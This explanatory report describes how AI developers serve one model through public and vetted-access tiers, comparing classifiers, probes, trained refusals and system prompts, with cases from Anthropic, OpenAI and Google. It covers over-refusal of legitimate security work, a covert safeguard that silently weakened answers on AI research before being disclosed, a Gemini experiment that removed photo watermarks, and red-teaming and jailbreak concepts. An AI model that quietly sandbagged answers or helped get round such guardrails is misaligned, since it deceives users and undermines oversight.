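# Why one AI model refuses a request in its public release and complies in an experimental or restricted tier, and how developers manage the gap

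## What a release tier is, and how one model comes to have several

A release tier is one form in which a developer offers an AI model, with its own users, guardrails and conditions of use. A guardrail is anything that stops the model from giving a harmful answer. In 2026 two leading US developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered their strongest models in several tiers at once. Some requests, especially in cybersecurity and biology, got different responses in different tiers.

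Suppose a security engineer finds a flaw in her company's software. She asks the public product for a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) to run against her own test machine, and the product declines. An engineer at a firm the developer has approved as a partner sends the same request to the same model and gets the exploit.

Both engineers are using a larger system built around the model, which they reach through a website or a programming interface. The model itself consists of its weights, the learned numbers that produce each answer. The developer also places standing instructions before the conversation, runs classifiers (separate AI systems that judge whether to block a request or an answer), and checks what the user's account permits. Changing any of these can change the answer, even if the weights stay the same.

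Developers can also train a model to refuse, which puts the guardrail in the weights. Tiers that run on the same weights all inherit that learned refusal. A classifier, by contrast, can be on for one account and off for another, so it is convenient for a developer who wants one model to serve two kinds of user.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

The clearest case dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's system card (2026), the technical document published with the launch, describes them as configurations of a single model with the same underlying weights. They have separate names because their safeguards differ. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists the same price for both: $10 per million input tokens (words or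 pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens.

Anthropic split the model because much advanced work in security and biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a defender may want an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, while an attacker wants it to break in. Their requests can be identical, in which case no classifier can distinguish them by the text alone. The requests differ in who is asking and what that person is entitled to test, which a tier with vetted users can take into account.

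Anthropic wants to prevent uplift, which is the help a malicious user gets from the model beyond what other available tools, such as search engines, already give. A dangerous-sounding answer that anyone can find in a textbook adds little uplift, while a new exploit for widely used software may add a great deal. Anthropic argues that models at the Mythos level now offer enough uplift for adversaries to work hard at jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the blocks. It defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets a user interact with the model as if the safeguards were absent, in effect giving public users the restricted tier.

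Fable 5 therefore carries classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is the bulk collection of a model's outputs to train a competing model. Anthropic also lists classifiers for work on building frontier AI systems. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user gets a notice. The main programming interface by default returns a refusal with a reason. The engineer in the example could get a weaker answer in an app and a refusal through the programming interface, even though both offer the model under the same name.

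In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such handover, and the company considers Fable 5's performance in those sessions effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. That figure is an average over all users, including people who write marketing copy or fix spreadsheets. The handover rate must be far higher for a security team or a virology laboratory, since Anthropic chose at launch to divert most biology and chemistry requests.

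The division between versions is also less clean than the two names suggest. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, received the model with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. A second programme, planned for the following weeks, was to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry blocks removed and the cybersecurity blocks still in place. In one passage of the launch post, Anthropic calls that version Fable 5 with safeguards removed, and in another it counts it as Mythos 5. Because the names are loose labels for combinations of settings, knowing which blocks are off for which accounts is more informative than knowing a version's name.

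Mythos models have safeguards too. The September 2026 successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again share identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one line and "more permissive safeguards" in its summary, and the test results fit the summary better. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests for agentic coding and computer use about as often as other recent Claude models did. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, which is direct evidence that surrounding text changes a model's answers even when its weights stay fixed. Anthropic has a separate version without safeguards, called "helpful-only", for testing.

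The claim that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported it on launch day, but reporters cannot check it because the company does not publish the weights. Benchmark scores are consistent with the claim. Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 when its classifiers do not fire and much like Opus 4.8 when they do, as one would expect if the classifiers were the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But most of those scores also come from Anthropic, and no independent evaluation of Mythos 5 was available when *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, appeared after the launch. Still, there is no obvious reason to doubt the claim, since training a second model of this size just to make it refuse more would be expensive and a classifier already produces the same result.

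### Unfinished versions and trusted users

The word "experimental" is confusing here because people use it for two unrelated things. One is how finished a release is, on a scale that runs from experimental through preview to stable. A tier on that scale is a maturity tier. Its guardrails may be looser than the final ones because the developer has not added those yet, or stricter because nobody has had time to find out which harmless requests they block. The developer may also be varying them on purpose to test the effects.

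At other times, "experimental" describes a version that only certain people may use. This is a trust tier, one of several that developers use to separate the public, verified users and invited partners. If the model answers more freely in a trust tier, the developer intended it to do so for those users, usually for a specified kind of work.

The Mythos line shows that the two scales, how finished a model is and who can use it, move separately. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group in April 2026, was both a preview and restricted, so that release alone didn't show whether Anthropic had restricted the model because it was unfinished. Mythos 5 replaced it two months later. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the new model as "no longer in preview" and still available only to select partners. Fable 5 was a finished model on general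 release, but Anthropic said its guardrails were stricter than ideal and would be loosened.

People who run or rely on such a release need this distinction to interpret a surprising answer. If a preview open to anyone writes an exploit on request, that may be a defect, and a customer who builds a product on that behaviour may find it gone in the stable version. If the model writes the same exploit for a vetted partner, it is working as intended. A user blocked by mistake because a guardrail is unfinished should report a bug, while a user in the wrong trust tier has to apply for a different one.

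### From staged release to several tiers at once

Developers first tried to manage this kind of risk by spreading a release over time. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, citing concerns about malicious applications (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In its later account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared: fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media.

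A version with 355 million parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) followed in May, then one with 774 million and finally the full model with 1.5 billion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, counts four sizes released over nine months. Between releases, OpenAI did research in-house and with outside partners, and it reported minimal evidence of misuse. It published the largest version's weights and code partly to help others detect the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had come out since the staged release began, but it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete one.

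MIT Technology Review reported that some people praised the experiment for starting a discussion, while others objected that several successful replications had made withholding the model pointless. The low number of misuse cases is weak evidence either way, because the delay may have worked or the danger may never have been large.

Staged release differs from the tiers of 2026 in two ways. The small GPT-2 was a weaker model overall, so holding back the large one withheld its good uses along with its bad ones. Each stage was also irreversible, because once OpenAI had published a set of weights, it could neither recall them nor choose who ran them.

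OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved users send requests to the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this new approach to deployment and treated GPT-3 as an early example. Under structured access, the developer offers controlled interaction with a model instead of the model itself. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

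He divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities. They can be built into the software or be procedural. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from its training data, or could vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fit this scheme closely. The classifiers are use controls in software, the vetting of partners is a procedural use control, and keeping the weights on servers under the developer's control protects both.

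Trust tiers need hosted models because of the second kind of control. If Anthropic had published the weights behind Fable 5, anyone could run them without the classifiers, which are separate programs, and immediately have something close to Mythos 5. Removing the refusals built into the weights would take more work, but Shevlane points out that a user who holds an open model can retrain it to remove such controls.

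Shevlane thinks a developer cannot publish just enough about a system to allow only the good uses, because users who know enough to run it at all can do whatever they like with it. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Published information also spreads beyond the people it was meant for, and its publisher cannot take it back.

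Two later episodes support his point. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, and the company lost control of the timetable. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended all access to both to comply with a US export control directive, which it could not have done if it had released the weights. It later restored access.

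A drawback of hosting is that one company decides who gets what access. Shevlane answers the criticism that structured access centralises power in developers' hands by saying that outside bodies could make the access decisions or governments could regulate them. He also grants that OpenAI's motives for hosting GPT-3 were partly commercial. Anthropic's launch met similar suspicion, and *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who saw the emphasis on safety as a way to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology. The article finds it reasonable to split a full model from a guarded one while security teams catch up, but objects to the limits on building competing AI systems. That objection has force, because those limits protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much they serve each.

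By late 2026, pairing a public version with a freer, restricted-access one was just one of several arrangements. Anthropic kept it for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share a model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November. Organisations apply for Mythos, the freer version, through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic also offers indirect access to Mythos by restricting the task instead of vetting the user. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer.

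OpenAI divides its range differently. It planned to release its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. On 5 November 2026, it added a tier for vetted security customers, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra with training for authorised vulnerability research. Further training changes the weights, so the public and restricted tiers share an origin but no longer use the same model. Their answers may therefore differ because of what each model has learned as well as the blocks around it.

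## Building the difference between tiers

OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, more permissive through further training. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, but Anthropic made Fable 5 stricter by adding classifiers. Developers can also use the system prompt (instructions given to the model before a conversation starts) and account permissions that switch guardrails off for particular users. Most products combine several of these methods, so lifting one guardrail for a trusted user has no effect if another still blocks the request.

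### Refusals in the weights

A model first learns from a large body of text. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. OpenAI began training refusals specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

A trained refusal needs no extra software and works wherever the model runs, including in tiers where the developer doesn't want it. Correcting a trained behavior requires more training. Before launch, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 gave specific advice on taking illegal drugs when it predicted that the user would take them anyway. To address this, Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's default system prompt in time for the launch and left the training fix for a later model.

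Trained refusals also interfere with safety tests. A developer testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon learns little from a refusal, because a jailbreak might bypass it. Developers therefore use helpful-only models, which have had their trained refusals removed. For the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version in expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help), uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons. It ran the automated tests on novel weapons with the final Mythos 5, because refusals did not lower the scores on those tests.

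The helpful-only version still considered refusing, or did worse than it could have, on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this was too rare to affect its conclusions. Some of the most important safety results for Mythos 5 come from this version rather than the final model. Anthropic expects the two to have similar dangerous capabilities, but it did not compare them directly.

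A helpful-only model is also useful for red-teaming, because an ordinary model might refuse to attack another model. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 and had it try to persuade Fable 5 to complete hacking tasks.

### Further training for trusted users

On 14 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security professionals. OpenAI calls it "cyber-permissive", meaning that it fine-tuned GPT-5.4 (trained it further for a narrower purpose) to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. The training also added abilities. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) lists some that the standard version lacks, including binary reverse engineering, which is analysing compiled software for flaws or malware without its source code.

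OpenAI followed it with the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June (*Daybreak*, 2026) and GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time, to find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) and to combine several flaws into one attack. Because of this extra training, GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol are only loosely the same model.

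The August release allows an unusually direct comparison between removing outside guardrails and changing the weights. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, now has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports how often each version completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. Public Sol completed 1.5%, Sol in Daybreak Blue 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

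Switching off the outside guardrails therefore added half a percentage point, and almost all of the refusals on this test came from the weights. The test concentrates on the most sensitive requests because OpenAI designed it to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses. Daybreak Blue can still help most defenders, who spend their time on things like incident response and malware analysis, where OpenAI says the outside guardrails do block legitimate work. The test is also internal to OpenAI, and it measures whether a model responds, which is easier than producing a working exploit.

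GPT-5.5-Cyber shows how hard it is to train refusals away selectively. OpenAI built the model for security specialists, but it still refused more than four in ten requests on the test, and researchers complained.

Further training also has side effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing benchmark, Sol in Daybreak Blue performed best under the standard limit of 300 turns. A customer who moves to the most permissive model may therefore get fewer refusals but worse results on some tasks. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue.

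The developer also has to assess each variant separately. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and placed it in the same "High" category for cybersecurity as Sol. A permissive variant refuses fewer requests, so it offers less protection if the wrong person gains access. OpenAI says it needs to deploy such models more restrictively and may limit their use where it cannot see what customers are doing, for example under contracts that forbid it to retain customer data.

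### The system prompt

Writing a few paragraphs of instructions is far cheaper than training a model, and developers can change the instructions in an afternoon. The instructions can also have a large effect. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through its programming interface with no system prompt and then with a near-final version of the prompt for claude.ai, its consumer website. On single harmful requests, the share of harmless responses rose from 96.94% to 98.51%. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that Fable 5 handled appropriately throughout rose from 58% to 96%. The margins of error on the second test are wide (14 points on the lower figure and 6 on the higher), but the 38-point improvement is well outside them.

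The instructions slightly raised the share of harmless requests the model refused, from 0.01% to 0.49%. A bigger weakness is that they protect only the product that contains them. A company that builds on Anthropic's API writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic can only encourage it to include similar safety instructions. The system prompt is therefore a reasonable way to set a consumer app's tone but a poor way to withhold a dangerous capability. The instructions are also just more text in the model's input, and a determined user can add text that pushes the model the other way.

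### One request through Fable 5

When the engineer asks Fable 5 for an exploit for her own test machine, she encounters a different kind of guardrail, a probe. This is a small detector trained to recognise signs of a forbidden topic in the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing her words and uses to produce an answer. Anthropic runs the probe on all traffic. If it finds no such signs, Fable 5 answers normally, subject to its trained refusals and any system prompt.

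If the probe flags her request, the system passes it to a trained classifier, which is a separate language model. The probe and classifier results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This saves money because the larger classifier runs only on traffic the probe flags. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, Anthropic introduced the current system earlier in 2026, and it catches harmful requests more reliably than the older one at much lower cost.

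To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because those would let an attacker work at scale.

If the system blocks her request, the apps pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice. The Messages API, the main programming interface, refuses it by default. The refusal includes a reason and a structured category, so her software can read it and retry with another model. She can also opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces fall back to Opus with no way to turn this off, and they record an event in the session each time.

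The fallback model may also refuse. Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker trained refusals and cyber safeguards, and Anthropic directs people with dual-use security work to Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program. The engineer could therefore see a notice that Opus has taken over and then get a refusal from Opus too.

The classifiers also keep checking a conversation after the first message. 10a Labs, a firm that tested them on a ransomware task, found that they reacted to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared. A long job can therefore start on Fable 5 and finish on Opus. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of ordinary command-line work, and helped lower its score to 84.3%. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Developers who use Fable 5 for such work can expect far more interruptions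 than Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions.

The classifiers block some harmless requests and also reduce privacy. In its launch post, Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks, attacks spread across many requests, and false positives. Anthropic can keep the data for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. The Verge reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule but allowed other Claude models that ran without retention.

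A Glasswing partner can make the same request through an account that permits the use of Mythos 5, where the cyber blocks are off. The model then writes the exploit unless it was trained to refuse. Anthropic can lift blocks one field at a time in this way, as it plans to do for biology. Developers can grant and revoke permissions quickly, without retraining the model. But permissions depend entirely on the user being the person the developer vetted, and they can't unlock anything the model was trained to refuse.

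### How far apart the two versions are

Fable 5 is stricter than Mythos 5 only in the fields its classifiers cover. Anthropic sent both versions harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no system prompt, and measured how often the response avoided helping with the harm. Fable 5 scored 96.94% and Mythos 5, the less restricted version, scored 97.09%, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Both scored 100% on single harmful requests about child safety. A vetted partner who asks Mythos 5 for help planning an act of violence should expect the same refusal as a member of the public.

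Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also perform almost equally well on ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

The results are very different on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build a working exploit. For more than half of the flaws, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off gained full control over what code would run. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

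On average, the flag came after 27 turns, so Fable 5 had often worked for a while before the classifiers acted. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but it bases this on how consistently the classifiers fire. In principle, the stronger model could do something useful in those first turns and leave Opus to finish. The launch post offers some evidence against this: Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's cyber evaluations when the company set it to stop at a block instead of falling back. However, nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs, so they only show what happens when a user asks openly.

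The boundary also covers some legitimate work. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because its cyber classifiers block that kind of task. OpenAI had made a similar skill, binary reverse engineering, a selling point of GPT-5.4-Cyber. Both companies thus treat analyzing compiled software as work for vetted users, and people who do it for a living will notice the difference between tiers much more than the averages suggest.

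### Working out which guardrail refused

OpenAI published four configurations' responses to the same request. The user wanted a Mac program that bypasses prompts from Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Such a program could help a thief get into someone's accounts or help a security tester show a client that such a theft is possible.

| Configuration | Training | Cyber guardrails around the model | Response | Where the refusal came from |
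|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | General-purpose | On | Refusal | Could be the weights or the outside guardrails |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Same as public Sol | Off | Refusal | The weights |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Specialised for security | Reduced for approved users | Refusal | Probably the weights, despite permissive training |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Sol with further security training | Reduced for approved users | Answer | No refusal |

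The two refusals from Sol begin in almost the same words, so a public user could not have told from the text whether an outside guardrail was involved. The response in Daybreak Blue resolves the question, because the model refused with those guardrails off. The table also shows why a customer who goes through the trouble of getting into a trusted tier might still be refused.

Trained refusals also depend heavily on how a request is framed. Sol turned down the Keychain program in Daybreak Blue but wrote V8 exploits for ExploitBench, where the setting makes it clear that the target is a test system. The completion rates alone therefore don't show that Sol refuses all offensive security work.

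Few users can try four configurations, but Anthropic's products offer other clues. A notice that Opus has taken over, or a refusal category in the API response, means that a classifier acted. If Fable 5 declines in its own words with no notice or category, the refusal came from the weights or the system prompt. A developer can tell which by sending the request through the API without a system prompt, repeating it several times because a model's answers vary between attempts. If the model then complies, the system prompt caused the refusal.

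The remedy for a refusal depends on whether a classifier or the model's training caused it. A user stopped by a classifier can report a false positive or apply for a tier where that classifier is off. Neither will help with a trained refusal. In that case, the user needs a differently trained model or a request that includes better evidence that the work is authorised.

### Whether users must be told

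The developer chooses whether to provide these clues, and Anthropic at first chose not to for one subject. The original system card for Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026, described a safeguard against frontier model development, meaning work on the most advanced AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the passage before Anthropic replaced it. Unlike the blocks for cybersecurity and biology, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would give a less effective answer instead of handing the request to another model.

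The card gave three examples of how this could work. With prompt modification, the system alters the text the model receives. Steering vectors adjust the model's internal activations while it answers, pushing its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or adjusted weights, which the system could switch on for flagged requests. If Anthropic used this last method, Fable 5 did not run on exactly the same weights as Mythos 5 when it answered those requests.

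Press accounts disagree about what happened. In the revised card, Anthropic refers to the version of the safeguard it "launched" and says it modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running, though some accounts describe the safeguard as a plan. Early prototypes repeatedly caused reasoning failures, which Anthropic says it fixed before release. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. The original passage contradicts both points. Anthropic had disclosed the policy on page 13 of a 319-page document, but users would get no sign when it weakened their answers. The reports cover what the card announced and how people reacted, but include no confirmed example of a weakened answer.

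*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi, records Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard drew strong criticism despite its small expected reach. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", and Understanding AI reported worries that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Late on 10 June, Anthropic said that it would make the safeguard visible. It revised the card the next day, and flagged requests now fall back to Opus visibly, as they do in the other restricted fields. A spokesperson told Goldman (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff" (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

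Anthropic said the safeguard was meant to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. A visible block would also do that, so secrecy needs a separate justification. The most plausible one is that a rival who sees a block knows when to rephrase a request, while a quietly worse answer gives no such signal. The same argument applies to hackers, who have at least as much motive to probe the boundary, yet Anthropic shows them the block.

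The case against secrecy is stronger. A user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately made worse may build on it, whereas a refusal would have let them look elsewhere. The small share of traffic affected doesn't reassure users, because they can't tell whether they are in it. They may suspect sabotage in any bad answer about machine learning, even though many are ordinary mistakes. Outside evaluators also can't tell whether they have measured the model or the safeguard.

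Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses the episode to argue that AI companies should take guarantees about inference, the stage when the model is answering, as seriously as their published specifications of how they train models to behave. A company can still change a model's trained behaviour at inference. A guarantee would be hard for outsiders to verify, for the same reason that the hidden safeguard was hard to detect, but a company that made a silent change would at least be breaking a promise. A reasonable minimum is for the developer to tell the user whenever a guardrail has blocked, rerouted or weakened an answer, and to name the broad category. It can do that without publishing the exact rule, as Anthropic already does for cybersecurity.

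Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible did not satisfy them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says that the restriction affects few people, but that some of them help the world outside the leading companies understand and use AI. Anthropic also warned Goldman that, with the visible block, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

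## Why guardrails change between experimental, preview and stable versions

Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately give different users different guardrails. The guardrails for a single user can also change over time, because a developer retunes filters, retrains the model and resets defaults as a release moves from experimental to preview to stable. Google's Gemini models are a good example, because Google uses these labels and programmers have complained publicly when the models' behaviour changed.

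### What the labels promise

Outside programmers use Google's models through the Gemini API. Google said in its *Gemini models* documentation in September 2025 that it releases experimental models to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly and show how fast it innovates. It could replace one experimental model with another without notice, and it did not guarantee that any would become stable. For example, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025, then replaced it with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Previews can also end without a stable release. By October 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and listed no stable Gemini 3 Pro.

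Google's advice on production use, meaning use in a finished product with real customers, has loosened over two years:

| Date of the documentation | Experimental models | Preview models |
|---|---|---|
| Google, November 2024 | "not for production use" | Same rule, because Google counted experimental models as previews |
| Google, September 2025 | "may not be suitable for production use" | "may not be suitable for production use" |
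| Google, October 2026 | Typically not suitable | "may be used for production", with at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal |

The October 2026 page omits the old warnings about unannounced swaps and models that never become stable. Google still tells developers that experimental models are not stable and may become unavailable.

These promises cover availability, billing, notice and limits on how many requests a customer can send, but not guardrails. A customer therefore can't tell from the word "experimental" whether a model will refuse more or less than its stable successor.

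A customer can also move to a different maturity tier without changing any code. Google offers names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which always point to the newest release of a model, whether stable, preview or experimental. In July 2026 Google promised two weeks' notice by email before any change to the release behind such a name. By October it promised notice only for "breaking changes", and it's unclear whether a new pattern of refusals would count.

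### Why an unfinished version refuses more or less

Before release, a developer can tune a filter only on its own test requests and guesses about what users will want. Real traffic then reveals harmless requests that the filter blocks and harmful ones that it allows, so the next version may be looser in some areas and stricter in others.

New kinds of output make this harder. A filter built for text can't assess an edited photograph, and the existing harm categories may not cover how people use the new feature. Gemini's adjustable filters cover categories such as harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous activities. Removing a photographer's watermark fits none of these, so even perfectly tuned filters could let it through.

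A developer may also leave some requests unblocked to find out what people try. Google says that lessons from experimental launches inform how it releases models more widely. Leaving them unblocked helps the developer but may harm people outside the test, such as the photographer.

Limiting the audience reduces that harm. In December 2024, Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash's image output to trusted testers first. In early 2025, it still described the feature as a private experimental release and prohibited testers from generating people or editing uploaded images of them. However, most experimental Gemini models were open to all API users. Limits on requests per customer slow down any one abuser but do little to stop thousands of people from each trying the same trick once.

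### How Gemini's adjustable filters work

Some settings are also supposed to become more restricted when a model reaches general availability, meaning the developer offers it as a finished product. Google's filter settings are an example, though the rule has less effect than it appears to.

The customer chooses a threshold for each harm category. In Google's *Safety settings*, the choices are "off", "block few", "block some" and "block most". If a novelist's crime scene were rated as having a medium probability of being dangerous content, "block some" and "block most" would stop it, and the other two settings would let it through.

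The Gemini API rates content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is arguably more violent.

Google Cloud, which sells the same models to businesses, handles this differently. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the Cloud API considers both probability and severity by default, while the web console uses only probability. The API could therefore block a prompt that a company had tested successfully in the console, even with the same threshold.

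On Google Cloud, the setting "BLOCK_NONE" removes automatic blocking but still returns the harm scores, so that customers can apply their own rules. Google says this setting "isn't available to all users" in generally available versions. It also offers "OFF", which blocks nothing, returns no scores, and is the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward. Customers without access to BLOCK_NONE can therefore turn off the adjustable filters anyway, and mainly lose the scores. This means the restriction on BLOCK_NONE can't explain why a current stable Gemini model refuses a request that its preview version answered.

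In at least one period, the defaults were looser for stable models. In November 2025, Google's documentation for the Gemini API listed the default in most categories as "block none" for newer stable models and "block some" for the rest. Elsewhere, the same page gave the default as blocking anything with a medium or higher probability of harm. Given such contradictions, customers should set every threshold explicitly.

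Turning off the adjustable filters leaves two other guardrails in place. One is a set of fixed protections that, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The other is the model's trained refusals, which the filter settings don't affect.

Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, but it may change them for the next one. A customer who moves from a preview to the stable version may therefore get a new filter along with the new model, even with identical settings.

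### Watermark removal in Gemini 2.0 Flash

On 12 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.0 Flash's image output to all developers in supported regions. *Experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash native image generation* (Kampf and Brichtova, 2025) asked for feedback to help finish a production-ready version. Within days, users were posting stock photographs in which the model had removed the watermarks and filled in the gaps.

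TechRadar's *Worryingly, Google Gemini's new AI image generation features* reported that its writer easily removed a watermark in AI Studio, Google's free website for developers. The resulting image was slightly degraded and carried a small Gemini logo. Google's consumer app would not remove watermarks, but it used a separate image model, Imagen 3, so the gap between the two products came from different models as well as different guardrails. Imagen 3's refusals suggest that Google already knew about the risk when it opened the experimental version.

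Other tests gave mixed results, which suggests that any guardrails the experiment had were inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks* described failed attempts to remove watermarks from several images, though its testers could generate pictures of celebrities. TechRadar found that the model often refused celebrity requests.

*Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* (Sherrer, 2025) noted that Google had labelled the model "experimental" and "not for production use", and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not allow watermark removal. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that using its tools to infringe copyright violated its terms of service and that the company was monitoring closely, as it did with all experimental releases. In effect, Google was relying on users to follow its terms while it monitored their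 use.

It isn't clear whether Google then added a block. One user wrote on 17 March that Gemini now refused, and Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures* suggested that Google might have intervened. A single refusal is weak evidence because the model was already inconsistent.

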